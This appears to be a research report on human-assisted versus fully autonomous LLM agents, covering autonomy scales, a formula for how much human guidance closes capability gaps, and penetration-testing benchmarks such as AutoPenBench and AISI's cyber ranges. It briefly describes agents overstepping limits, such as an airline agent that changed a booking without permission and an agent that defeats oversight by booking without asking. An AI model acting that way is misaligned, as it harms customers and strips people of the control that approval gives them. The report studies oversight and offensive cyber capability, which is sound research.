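# Human-assisted and fully autonomous LLM agents: whether guidance closes capability gaps, and when an agent should hand over control

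## How LLM agents work and the ways a person can take part

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text it is given. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. These agents write and test software, search the web, fill in forms and deal with customers. Some do a whole job alone, while others work with an operator, a person who guides or supervises the agent or takes over from it. The operator may be a customer, a programmer or an employee on call.

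Researchers disagree about what counts as an agent, though both definitions below exclude chatbots that only talk. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 widely used agents. Their definition requires an agent to manage at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, have permission to change things on a computer, and cope with vague requests.

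### The agent loop

Changing a flight illustrates the loop. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents at a simulated airline desk. The desk has a written policy, a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and a dozen tools. Half of the tools can only read the database, and the rest can alter it. Suppose a customer writes in asking to fly a day later, in the cheapest economy seat.

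That message and the policy make up the instruction. The model reasons in text about what information it still needs. The policy requires a user number and a reservation number before any change, so the agent's first action is to ask for them, and the customer's reply is its first observation. Its next action is a tool call that fetches the reservation. If the ticket is basic economy, the rules forbid a change of flight. With any other ticket, the customer can change flights as long as the route and the type of trip stay the same. The agent then searches the next day's flights, compares prices and lists the details of the change. It must wait for an explicit "yes" before calling the tool that rewrites the booking. That tool does not check the airline's rules, so if the agent has misread the ticket, the forbidden change goes through.

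The software adds every message, action and result to a history, which serves as the agent's memory of the task. Barres and colleagues describe the loop mathematically. The state *s* consists of the databases and the history, and an action *a* is either a tool call or a message. A transition function, T(*s*, *a*) → (*s′*, *o*), maps the state and action to a new state and an observation, from which the next turn starts. A reward function scores the outcome between 0 and 1.

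The full version has two players because the person also acts. In the benchmark's telephone-support tasks, the agent can turn on roaming from the company's side, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone.

A fully autonomous agent receives a task and gets no human input until it finishes or stops. A human-assisted agent, also called semi-autonomous, does most of the work itself but gets human input along the way. The airline's policy rules out full autonomy because the customer must say "yes" to every change. The same model with the same tools could run fully autonomously if the airline dropped that rule and the customer gave the numbers, the date, the cabin and the payment card in the first message.

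### Clarification, feedback and control

*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, includes three forms of human input in its definition of a human-agent system: clarification, feedback and control. Clarification supplies information that the agent lacks or cannot safely infer, such as which of two reservations the customer wants to change. Feedback corrects work in progress, as when the customer objects that the connection in a proposed itinerary is too short. Control is direct intervention in the agent's actions, as when the customer approves the change, vetoes it, or closes the chat and rebooks on the airline's website.

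Zou and colleagues also count human input that arrives before a task starts or after it ends, such as a detailed brief or a review of the finished work. In this report, an agent that gets a long brief and a strict review but no human input in between is still fully autonomous.

Either the agent or the person can start the exchange. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 human interruptions in Claude Code, its programming agent, and had Claude sort the reasons. When the agent stopped, 13% of the stops were to clarify a vague request, 12% to ask for missing passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. When people interrupted, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction; in 7% of cases they wanted to take the next step themselves. All three forms occur in ordinary use, but they overlap. The largest group of agent stops (35%) offered the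 user a choice between approaches, which is partly feedback on a plan and partly control over what happens next. The shares rely on a model's sorting and come from one product for programmers, so they could be quite different in another trade.

### Requests, handovers and oversight

An agent requests help when it asks a person for something, such as a reservation number or approval, and then continues the task itself. In a handover, the agent passes the decision, or the rest of the task, to a person. The airline agent in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) has one tool for asking the customer a question and another for transferring the customer to a human colleague.

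A handover helps only when the person has some power or knowledge that the agent lacks. The airline's policy allows a transfer only when the request is beyond what the agent can do. For example, the agent must transfer a customer who wants to cancel a trip after flying the first leg. Transferring a customer who wants to add a passenger to an existing reservation is pointless, because under the policy human staff cannot change the number of passengers either.

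Handing over control well also takes more skill than stopping when stuck. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a six-level scale by Mirsky (2025) on which a level 2 agent can carry out well-defined sub-tasks alone. A level 3 agent must also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and transfer control without prompting, so an agent that hits an obstacle and waits for someone to notice does not reach level 3.

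People take part either to help the agent succeed (assistance) or to prevent harm (oversight). When an agent books a flight, assistance aims to get the customer on the right flight, while oversight aims to prevent harms such as a charge that nobody agreed to. One approval can serve both purposes, since a customer who reads the details before saying "yes" may catch a wrong date as well as an unexpected fee. But an agent can also succeed at the task while defeating the oversight, for example by picking exactly the right flight and booking it without asking.

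Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that people treat plans and permission requests differently. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, which is mainly a chance to steer the work, users reject 39% of the plans. When it asks permission to run a single command, which is mainly a safeguard, they reject 3% of the requests. Some of the difference arises because most commands are routine and should be approved, but Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands without looking.

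A person can also oversee an agent without approving each step. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have stopped checking actions in advance and started watching the agent and stepping in. On this view, oversight depends on whether a person can intervene when it matters.

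### Degrees of autonomy

Long before language models, engineers were grading the levels of automation between a tool that acts only on command and an agent that works alone. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a job into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying the action out. The flight agent gathers and compares fares with no human involvement, leaves the decision to the customer, and then makes the change automatically, so a single level of automation doesn't describe it well.

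Single scales are still popular, and two of them recur in research on LLM agents. The Human Agency Scale, from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025), is based on how much the person is involved. At H1 the agent handles the task on its own. At H2 it needs minimal human input to perform at its best. H3 is an equal partnership that outperforms either side alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to complete the task, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. Higher levels are not better; H1 and H2 suit automation, while H3 to H5 suit tools that extend what a worker can do. Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers about tasks from their own jobs, and equal partnership was the most common preference in 45.2% of the 104 occupations.

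As worded, these levels describe what a task needs. Other researchers use them to set up experiments or to describe what people actually do. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs the same tasks at different levels. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to grade about 250,000 conversations on Anthropic's chat service. The person led and the AI assisted in 72% of them, while the AI worked alone or with minimal input in 18.2%. The sample excluded Anthropic's agent products, so these shares cannot be assumed to hold for agents.

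AI-led work made up 58.7% of conversations about creating presentations and only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. But almost every kind of task had conversations across the whole range, so the task alone did not determine how much the AI led, and users settled this as they went.

The other scale comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay by Feng and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It classifies agents by the role they leave to the user, and it runs in the opposite direction, with the most autonomous agents at the highest level. The essay uses a research report as its running example; the last column below applies the levels to the flight.

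| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Rebooking a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plan and direct the work, calling on the agent when useful | The customer searches; the agent explains fare rules on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, and take over at any time | The agent finds flights; the customer compares them and may fill in the form |
| L3 | Consultant | Give preferences and corrections, often with no direct way to take over | The agent asks whether price or arrival time matters more, then continues |
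| L4 | Approver | Remove obstacles and sign off important actions | The agent picks a flight and asks for a "yes" before it pays |
| L5 | Observer | Watch the activity log and use an emergency off-switch | The agent rebooks and pays; the customer reads the confirmation |

In the table, "operator" means only someone who drives the work, but in its wider sense the word covers the user at every level. The difference between L3 and L4 is the subtlest. At L3 the agent asks the user, as a consultant, an open question about what the report should look like, while at L4 the agent has already chosen a format and the user, as an approver, can accept or refuse it.

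### Autonomy and capability

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy is separate from capability, so moving up such a ladder towards L5 does not necessarily mean that models have improved. Capability is how well an agent performs on tests, while autonomy is how far its developers have designed it to act without its user. Developers can make a very strong agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do a simple, well-defined job alone. An agent's tools are separate from both its capability and its autonomy. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent with permission only to read records can run almost unattended even under strict rules, because it cannot alter anything.

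A product change in August 2026 came close to demonstrating that an agent can ask for approval less often without a new model. Claude Code used to ask for manual approval of each action by default. On August 14, Anthropic changed the default for new sessions on most of its plans, so that an automatic check reviews each action and the agent returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Organisations that deploy agents make similar choices, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) treats the level of autonomy they permit as a statement of how much accountability they will accept. Its informal labels for the human role run from "hands on" to "mind off". It recommends more caution with an agent that controls a chemical plant than with one that edits code, since programmers can undo an edit.

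In practice, people give more autonomy to agents that perform well. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Code's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But among all Claude Code users, the longest stretches of unattended work grew smoothly between October 2025 and January 2026. If capability alone drove this growth, we would expect jumps at each model release, so growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably account for part of the rise.

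The Knight Institute essay itself partly blurs the two. It proposes measuring autonomy by running an agent alone on a set of tasks and rating it L5 if it reaches a chosen success rate. If it falls short, a helper gives approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration until the agent passes, and the help it needed determines its level. An agent that fails alone therefore can't be rated L5, whatever its developers intended. The test measures how much help an agent needs, even though the definition concerns how much help its design lets it receive. These can differ, because an agent may need help and have no way to get it, or may stop for approval at every step of a job it could have finished alone.

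The essay also leaves open when an agent should consult its user and how it can reliably tell which actions need approval. At the airline desk, several parties share that decision. The company settled part of it in advance with the rule about the "yes", the model judges whether a request falls outside its scope, and the customer can interrupt at any time. Two questions therefore apply to any human-assisted agent. The first is whether the agent and the person together succeed where the agent alone would have failed. The second is who decides when help is needed: the agent, the person, or whoever wrote the rules.

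## What it means for human guidance to close a capability gap

A claim that human help makes up for what an agent lacks rests on three success rates, all on the same tasks. The autonomous rate is the share of tasks the agent completes alone, and the assisted rate is the share it completes when a person takes part. The reference rate is the standard the agent is supposed to reach, such as a skilled person's rate or a perfect score. The capability gap is the reference rate minus the autonomous rate, and guidance closes this share of it:

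share closed = (assisted − autonomous) / (reference − autonomous)

A share of 0% means the help made no difference, and 100% means the assisted agent reached the reference. The share exceeds 100% when the agent and the person together beat the reference, and falls below 0% when the person makes the agent perform worse. Experiments measure the autonomous and assisted rates, but the evaluator has to choose the reference, and that choice can change the share substantially.

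### CowPilot and the choice of reference

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension that lets an LLM agent and its user take turns on a website. The agent highlights the button or text field it is about to use, explains why, and goes ahead after at most five seconds unless the user objects. The user can pause it, do a few steps by hand and give control back. The extension records the user's clicks and typing, and a language model translates them into the agent's own list of actions so that the agent can continue. The user's guidance is mostly control, though corrections also work as feedback.

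They tested the extension on 27 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of everyday jobs on self-hosted websites, with three of the authors as the users. Running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the agent alone completed 48% of the tasks. The people alone completed 89%, and the two together completed 95%.

Guidance raised the agent's score from 48 to 95. Measured against the person's score of 89, this closed (95 − 48) / (89 − 48) = 47/41, or about 115% of the gap. Measured against a perfect score, it closed 47/52, or 90%. An office that now does this work by hand would want the first number, because it compares the person and agent together with the office's current staff. The second is more useful if every failed order costs money, since one task in twenty still goes wrong.

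Ou and colleagues also ran the agent on a much smaller model, Llama 8B, which is nearly helpless alone.

| Model | Agent alone | Together | Gap to the person closed | Gap to a perfect score closed | Steps taken by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48% | 95% | 115% | 90% | 1.1 of 7.5 |
| Llama 8B | 4% | 81% | 91% | 80% | 4.2 of 8.9 |

With human help, the Llama agent closed 91% of the gap, but its users did better without it. Because they could take over at any time, even a useless agent should end up close to the person's own success rate, provided the person takes over soon enough. The share of the gap closed should therefore be reported alongside how much of the work the person did. People took 9.9 steps per task working alone, 1.1 with the GPT-4o agent, and 4.2 with the Llama agent, which also lowered accuracy by eight points. These counts slightly overstate how much effort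 the agents save, because watching an agent takes attention but isn't counted as a step.

The 115% figure is also less precise than it looks. With only 27 tasks, the six-point difference between the pair and the person alone amounts to fewer than two tasks. The users had also built the tool, and they could overrule the agent's judgment of whether it had succeeded. It is safer to conclude that the pair did about as well as the person alone, with far fewer steps.

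The formula becomes unstable as the agent's score alone approaches the reference. Suppose a better agent scored 85% alone and 95% with help. Guidance would add only ten points but close 10/4, or 250%, of the gap to the person's 89%. If the agent scored 89% alone, the formula would divide by zero, and above that it would give a negative share even when help raised the score. Reports of the share closed should therefore include the raw rates.

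Measuring the gap to a perfect score avoids some of this trouble and gives the share a concrete meaning. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of real jobs from a labour market, first has the agent try each job alone, then measures the rescue rate, which is how often the agent passes with human help on the jobs it failed. If the agent completes *s* of *N* jobs alone and human help rescues *b* of the remaining *N* − *s*, the assisted rate is (*s* + *b*)/*N*, and the share of the gap closed is *b*/(*N* − *s*), which is the rescue rate. The two numbers can differ when the person takes part from the start, as in CowPilot or in the runs from which HAS-BENCH derives its rescue rates, because a person can also spoil a task that the agent would have completed alone.

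### AutoPenBench, the standard comparison

The best-known comparison of a solo and an assisted agent comes from computer security. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before criminals do. *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) contains 33 penetration tests, each with at least one deliberately vulnerable machine on a closed virtual network. The agent has to find the weakness and use it to obtain a secret string of text, called a flag. It succeeds only if it submits the flag.

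The 22 simple tasks resemble exercises from introductory courses. The 11 realistic ones reproduce publicly documented flaws in real software from 2014 to 2024, all rated high or critical in severity. Both versions of the agent ran on GPT-4o, with output randomness set as low as possible, and had up to 30 steps for a simple task and 60 for a realistic one. The agent solved 7 of the 33 tasks (21%) alone and 21 (64%) with a person's help.

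| Tasks | Number | Solved alone | Solved with a person | Gap to a perfect score closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 | 1 | 4 | 75% |
| Web security | 7 | 2 | 4 | 40% |
| Network security | 6 | 3 | 4 | 33% |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| All simple tasks | 22 | 6 | 13 | 44% |
| Realistic tasks | 11 | 1 | 8 | 70% |
| All tasks | 33 | 7 | 21 | 54% |

A perfect score is a fair reference here, because the benchmark's builders worked out a solution to every task. They did not measure a person working alone, so the CowPilot calculation can't be repeated. Guidance closed 72% of the gap to a professional who would solve 80% of the tasks, and all of the gap to one who would solve only 64%. The conference version of the paper, by Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues (2025), calls 21% insufficient for production and treats 64% as a viable path to deployment. That implies another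 reference, the success rate a company would need before relying on the agent, but the paper doesn't specify it.

The person helped more on the realistic tasks than on the simple ones, contrary to what one might expect. On the realistic tasks, the solo agent always found the target machine but recognised the weakness only about half the time. With a person's help, it recognised all 11 weaknesses, then exploited nine of them and ran out of steps on one before it could submit the flag. The agent's workstation had ready-made code for each of these flaws, so once the agent was pursuing the right one, it had little left to work out.

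In cryptography, the agent solved only one of four exercises even with human guidance. The builders had made these exercises by hand, and the agent often saw what was wrong with the encryption but couldn't complete the exercise. In one web task, the assisted agent kept repeating an approach that suited a different kind of flaw. Guidance therefore seems to have helped most where the agent could carry out each step but was heading in the wrong direction.

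A person gives the assisted agent one sub-task, such as finding the target machine on the network. The agent then works alone in the same loop as the solo version, summarising what has happened so far, writing out a thought, choosing an action and reading the result. Before each step, the model answers a separate true-or-false prompt about whether it has completed the sub-task.

If the answer is true, or if the agent has used all the steps allowed for the sub-task, another prompt instructs the model to write a report for the person. The software then replaces the agent's working memory with the report. The agent waits while the person reads the report and writes the next sub-task, and the cycle repeats until the agent submits the flag or runs out of steps. The person steps in after every sub-task, whether or not the agent needs help, but never approves individual actions.

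### What produced the gain

The assisted run differed from the solo run in at least four ways. A person contributed knowledge, someone split the task into pieces, the agent started each piece with its memory cleared, and the agent tried again when the person sent it back. Gioacchini and colleagues mainly credit splitting the task, which kept the agent focused, and clearing the memory, which removed useless text from the model's input. Either explanation could be right, but their experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes from those of the other two.

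The example set of sub-tasks shows why the causes are hard to separate. The first instructions are to find the machine and get in under a given user name, the kind of information the solo agent's task description already contains. Another instruction is only to keep exploring. A third tells the agent that it has misused a particular weakness, does not yet have administrator rights, and should correct the mistake. Part of that is expert feedback, though a careful reader of the agent's report might have noticed the missing rights without any security knowledge. The conference version assumes an operator who knows the vulnerabilities, so some of the guidance may have come close to giving away the answer.

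Four control conditions would help to separate the causes.

| Control condition | What a score near 64% would suggest |
|---|---|
| Repeated solo runs, with at least as many model calls as the assisted run | Extra attempts are enough |
| A solo agent whose memory gives way to its own report every few steps | Clearing the memory is enough |
| A program that writes the sub-tasks, with no clearing of memory | Splitting the task is enough |
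| A person without security skills in the operator's place | Common sense and the assisted design are enough, without expert knowledge |

Some causes may work only in combination. An agent can safely clear its memory at the end of a sub-task, when a report can sum up the finished work, but if it does so at an arbitrary moment, it may lose something it needs. A good experiment would therefore also test splitting the task and clearing the memory together, with no person involved.

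A better comparison of the assisted and solo agents would also repeat every run, because the result on any single task could easily be luck. The overall difference of 14 tasks out of 33 is hard to attribute to luck. In the main test, the solo agent failed one of the access-control tasks, but when Gioacchini and colleagues ran that task ten more times, it exploited the weakness in four of them. At that rate, at least one of four independent tries would succeed 87% of the time.

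*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) comes close to isolating the effect of splitting a task into smaller questions. It uses 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams solve security puzzles to recover flags. In the guided mode, the agent answers a fixed series of questions that lead up to the flag, with five steps and one answer for each. It keeps its memory between questions, and no live person reads its work or changes the plan.

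Guidance of this kind barely helped, even though the questions contain hints and the guided mode often allows more total steps than the 15 of the unguided mode. The average across the eight models rose by about one percentage point. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. GPT-4o rose from 12.5% to 17.5%, or two more tasks out of 40, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%.

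Splitting a task in advance is therefore unlikely to account for a jump from 21% to 64% by itself. The comparison is loose, though, because many *Cybench* tasks are much harder, and a list of sub-tasks is little use to an agent that cannot do them. The hardest task took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, and without guidance no model solved any task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

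In PentestGPT, a 2023 system by Gelei Deng and colleagues, the model plans the penetration test and proposes commands, and the person carries out every step and reports back. PentestGPT hardly counts as a human-assisted agent in the sense used here, because the agent does not do most of the work itself. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports PentestGPT's best-known result, which is that it completed 228.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-3.5 used directly and 58.6% more than GPT-4. These gains measure the effect of the software built around the model, so they are little evidence of what the person added.

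*PentestEval* (2025), a later benchmark, comes closer to isolating the person's effect. In its end-to-end tests, PentestGPT succeeded 39% of the time when a person carried out its commands and 31% when a program did. The person closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score (8 of 69 points), perhaps by fixing small mistakes along the way. If this result generalizes, a person who only carries out the model's plan adds much less than one who sets the plan, as people did in *AutoPenBench*.

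*Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), which compared many automated testing systems on a common benchmark, identifies memory management as a key factor in their performance. This gives some support to the explanation that clearing the agent's memory helped. But the solo agent in *AutoPenBench* worked from a fresh summary at every step, so clearing its memory may have added less than it would for an agent that rereads its whole history. The same comparison found that external knowledge bases brought no gain in most cases. If the gain from guidance came from the operator's knowledge, it was probably knowledge of what to do next on that particular machine, which a general reference does not supply.

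In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) reran all 33 *AutoPenBench* tasks without human input, using four open-weight models. They gave a simple agent up to 16 independent attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. They also tested their own system, CyberEvolver, which has a model diagnose each failed attempt and then rewrites the agent's instructions and skills before the next one.

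| Model | Simple agent, 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4% | 50.3% | 51.5% | 60.6% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.5% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.4% | 41.2% | 42.4% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.4% | 22.9% | 24.3% | 63.6% |

Going from one attempt to four added between 8 and 16 points, and the next twelve attempts added almost nothing. By the formula, four attempts closed between 11% and 24% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with the 54% that a person closed in 2024. Retries probably explain part of the 2024 gain, but well short of all of it. Retrying also requires a way to recognise success, such as the hidden flag in a benchmark, and real tests have no flag.

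Longer attempts may help an agent more than additional ones. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared seven models on simulated network attacks. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget grew by the same factor, with no observed plateau. The solo agent of 2024 had to stop after 30 or 60 steps, so it may have done worse partly because it had too few steps. But the assisted agent had the same limits, and a person who steers an agent away from a dead end leaves it more steps for useful work.

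The most likely explanation of the 2024 gain is that somebody who could tell when the agent had gone wrong kept redirecting it, which the list of four only partly captures. CyberEvolver's results point to this explanation. With the same budget of 16 attempts, it beat the simple agent by between 9 and 39 points. It works out what went wrong on a target and changes the plan for the next attempt, much as the person in *AutoPenBench* did after each report. General advice did worse. Fan and colleagues also tried a method that builds up one written playbook across all the targets, and with three of the four models it scored below the simple agent when each had four attempts. Only the run with an unskilled person would show how much security knowledge the redirection in 2024 took.

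### Whether the 2024 gap still exists

On the original 33 tasks, autonomous agents have overtaken the assisted agent of 2024. CyberEvolver solved 24 tasks (72.7%) with its best model, compared with 21 for GPT-4o assisted by a person. With three other models, it solved 22, 21 and 20. The best autonomous result that Fan and colleagues found in earlier work was 45.45%.

The result depends heavily on the number of attempts allowed and the agent's design. In a single attempt, the best of the four models averaged 52.5%, below the old assisted score. When Fan and colleagues ran *AutoPenBench*'s own solo agent on the newer models, with four attempts per task, it reached only 27% to 42%. Newer models in the old design therefore leave a good part of the 2024 gap open, and most of the progress in closing it also required a better agent.

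Other autonomous systems have also outperformed human-operated ones. *APT-Agent* (2026) reports that a fully autonomous agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs (84.29%) against seven kinds of target, while PentestGPT succeeded in 18.57%. However, the experimenters restricted the human's role in PentestGPT for fairness, which put it at a disadvantage because it depends on that help. PentestGPT's own successor offers a better comparison. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that PentestGPT v2 completes up to 91% of tasks on capture-the-flag benchmarks with the strongest models. Its key addition is an estimate of how hard each line of attack is likely to be, which helps the agent decide whether to continue or try something else, a decision an operator could make for it in 2024.

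The open-weight models in the *AutoPenBench* rerun also lag behind the strongest closed ones. In 2026, AISI found that the open models it tested performed about as well on 70 security tasks as closed models released four or five months earlier.

The strongest models have improved quickly on AISI's security tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later AISI measured a 73% success rate on such tasks for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that every current frontier model has fully solved AISI's basic tasks since at least February 2026. The simple tasks in *AutoPenBench* come from introductory courses, so the strongest models would very probably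 solve most of them without human help, although none of these results comes from *AutoPenBench*.

The length of the tasks that models can complete shows the same trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures this length as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI estimated in February 2026 that it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models exceeded the trend. They succeeded nearly every time on the longest tasks in the set, which would take an expert up to 12 hours, so the set could no longer measure the limit of their ability.

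AISI also tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. On December 1, AISI reported on a much better defended network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both OpenAI models solved it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

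According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, attacking this network is far harder than exploiting a single machine with a well-known flaw, which GPT-4o failed to do in 10 of 11 cases.

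A capability gap can also be measured against human professionals. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) tested ten professionals and seven agents on a live university network of about 8,000 computers. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, found nine valid vulnerabilities and came second overall, behind one professional. It therefore had no gap to close with a typical professional, only with the best one. Existing agents such as Codex did worse than most of the professionals. The paper also reports that agents raised more false alarms than people and had trouble with graphical interfaces, so a person who checked the findings or operated those interfaces might still have helped.

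The 2024 figures are still used to describe the field. *PentestChain* (September 2026) describes *AutoPenBench* as a common reference on which autonomous agents do far worse than assisted ones. That is accurate for GPT-4o in 2024, but out of date for what agents can now do alone. The newer experiments reran only the autonomous half of the comparison, so they do not show how much a person would add to a current agent. AISI notes that a human steering the agent could improve its results, but it did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

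Such an improvement could not show up in the success rate on Zero Energy. All 12 autonomous runs succeeded, so the formula divides by zero. A person could still save time or money, since the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Measuring a new rescue rate would require tasks that the strongest agents still fail.

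## Which kinds of help work, and when help does harm

The operator in *AutoPenBench* supplied user names, pointed out mistakes and chose the next target, so it is unclear which of these caused the jump from 21% to 64%. Wu and colleagues built HAS-BENCH to separate the effects of different kinds of help. It contains 397 tasks in six domains: customer service for a shop, a telephone company and an airline, plus coding, research and bargaining. Experimenters can allow clarification, feedback and control separately or together.

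In one airline task, a customer asks to fly a day later in economy. The agent working alone kept the customer in business class and changed the booking without permission. When a person took part, the agent corrected the cabin error by asking for clarification about the cabin and the flights. It also showed the customer what it had found and gave them control over the booking by getting approval before changing anything.

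### How much a person adds

Wu and colleagues compared full autonomy (H1 on the Human Agency Scale) with equal partnership (H3) for five models. Partnership raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, gained 16.9 points, while the small Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.2. GPT-4.1 improved most on research tasks, from 13.3% to 66.7%.

These averages weight each domain equally, so 30 research tasks count as much as 115 coding tasks. The table below converts GPT-4.1's percentages into numbers of tasks, including those it solved only with a partner and those it solved only when working alone.

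| Domain | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved in partnership | Rescued | Broken | Human share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 31 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 24% |
| Bargaining | 27 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 52% |
| Coding | 115 | 45 | 60 | 24 | 9 | 32% |
| Research | 30 | 4 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 20% |
| Retail | 94 | 32 | 40 | 16 | 8 | 26% |
| Telecom | 100 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 32% |
| All | 397 | 90 | 141 | 73 | 22 | |

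With help, GPT-4.1 solved a net 51 more of the 397 tasks, a gain of 12.8 percentage points. However, it failed 22 tasks with help that it had solved alone. Each task ran only once in each condition, so chance probably explains some of these failures and some of the tasks solved only with help.

More human input did not bring larger gains. GPT-4.1 gained most in research, where the person took the smallest share of the steps. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the person took 94% of the steps in bargaining, and the pair solved none of the tasks. With the Llama agent, human input made up 41% of the steps on coding tasks, but the agent produced a gradable result in only 36% of them, and its success rate did not change. CowPilot's users could make up for a similarly weak Llama agent by taking over, but the person in HAS-BENCH mostly answers the agent's requests, so the agent must be able to do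 the work.

An agent can also fail by ignoring the person. Claude Sonnet 4 delivered a proposal for 87% of the research tasks, but the person took only 11% of the steps, and none of the proposals passed.

Part of the gain comes from information that the solo agent never received. In 221 of the 397 tasks (56%), the main difficulty is a fact that only the user knows or a requirement that nobody has stated. Wu and colleagues also excluded any scenario that an agent could complete in the same way without a person. The 8.4-point gain therefore applies to tasks selected to need a person, and it would probably be smaller on ordinary work. A useful control would give the solo agent all the user's facts in its first message. The coding and research gains are less open to this objection, because the agent gets the specification or research goal at the start.

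GPT-4.1 also played the user in these experiments, following a script. When Wu and colleagues replaced this simulated user with three other models on a sample of 60 tasks, the GPT-4.1 agent gained 15.0 to 25.0 points, compared with 11.7 with the original. The gain therefore does not depend on one simulator, though real people may behave differently from all four. The five agents date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may gain more or less.

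### Matching the help to the failure

To find out which form of input helped, Wu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with only one form available at a time. They grouped the tasks by the main reason a person was needed. The table shows the rescue rate for five of the groups. For actions that need permission, it shows the share of tasks in which the agent took no protected action without approval.

| Why the task needs a person | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
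|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user has facts the agent lacks | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Nobody has stated a requirement | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people must agree on what they want | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| The work needs several rounds of review | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changes midway | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
| An action needs permission (safety) | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

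Clarification worked best for missing facts and hidden requirements. Feedback worked almost as well for missing facts, probably because a person who sees a wrong attempt can supply the fact the agent lacked. It did much worse with hidden requirements. Wu and colleagues conclude that it is more useful for the agent to learn these requirements before it commits to a solution. A programmer who learns only after finishing the code that it must run on an old system may have to start again.

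Feedback was the most effective single form of help wherever the work developed over time. A reviewer cannot list every fault in a draft before it is written, and two colleagues may not discover that they disagree until they see a proposal.

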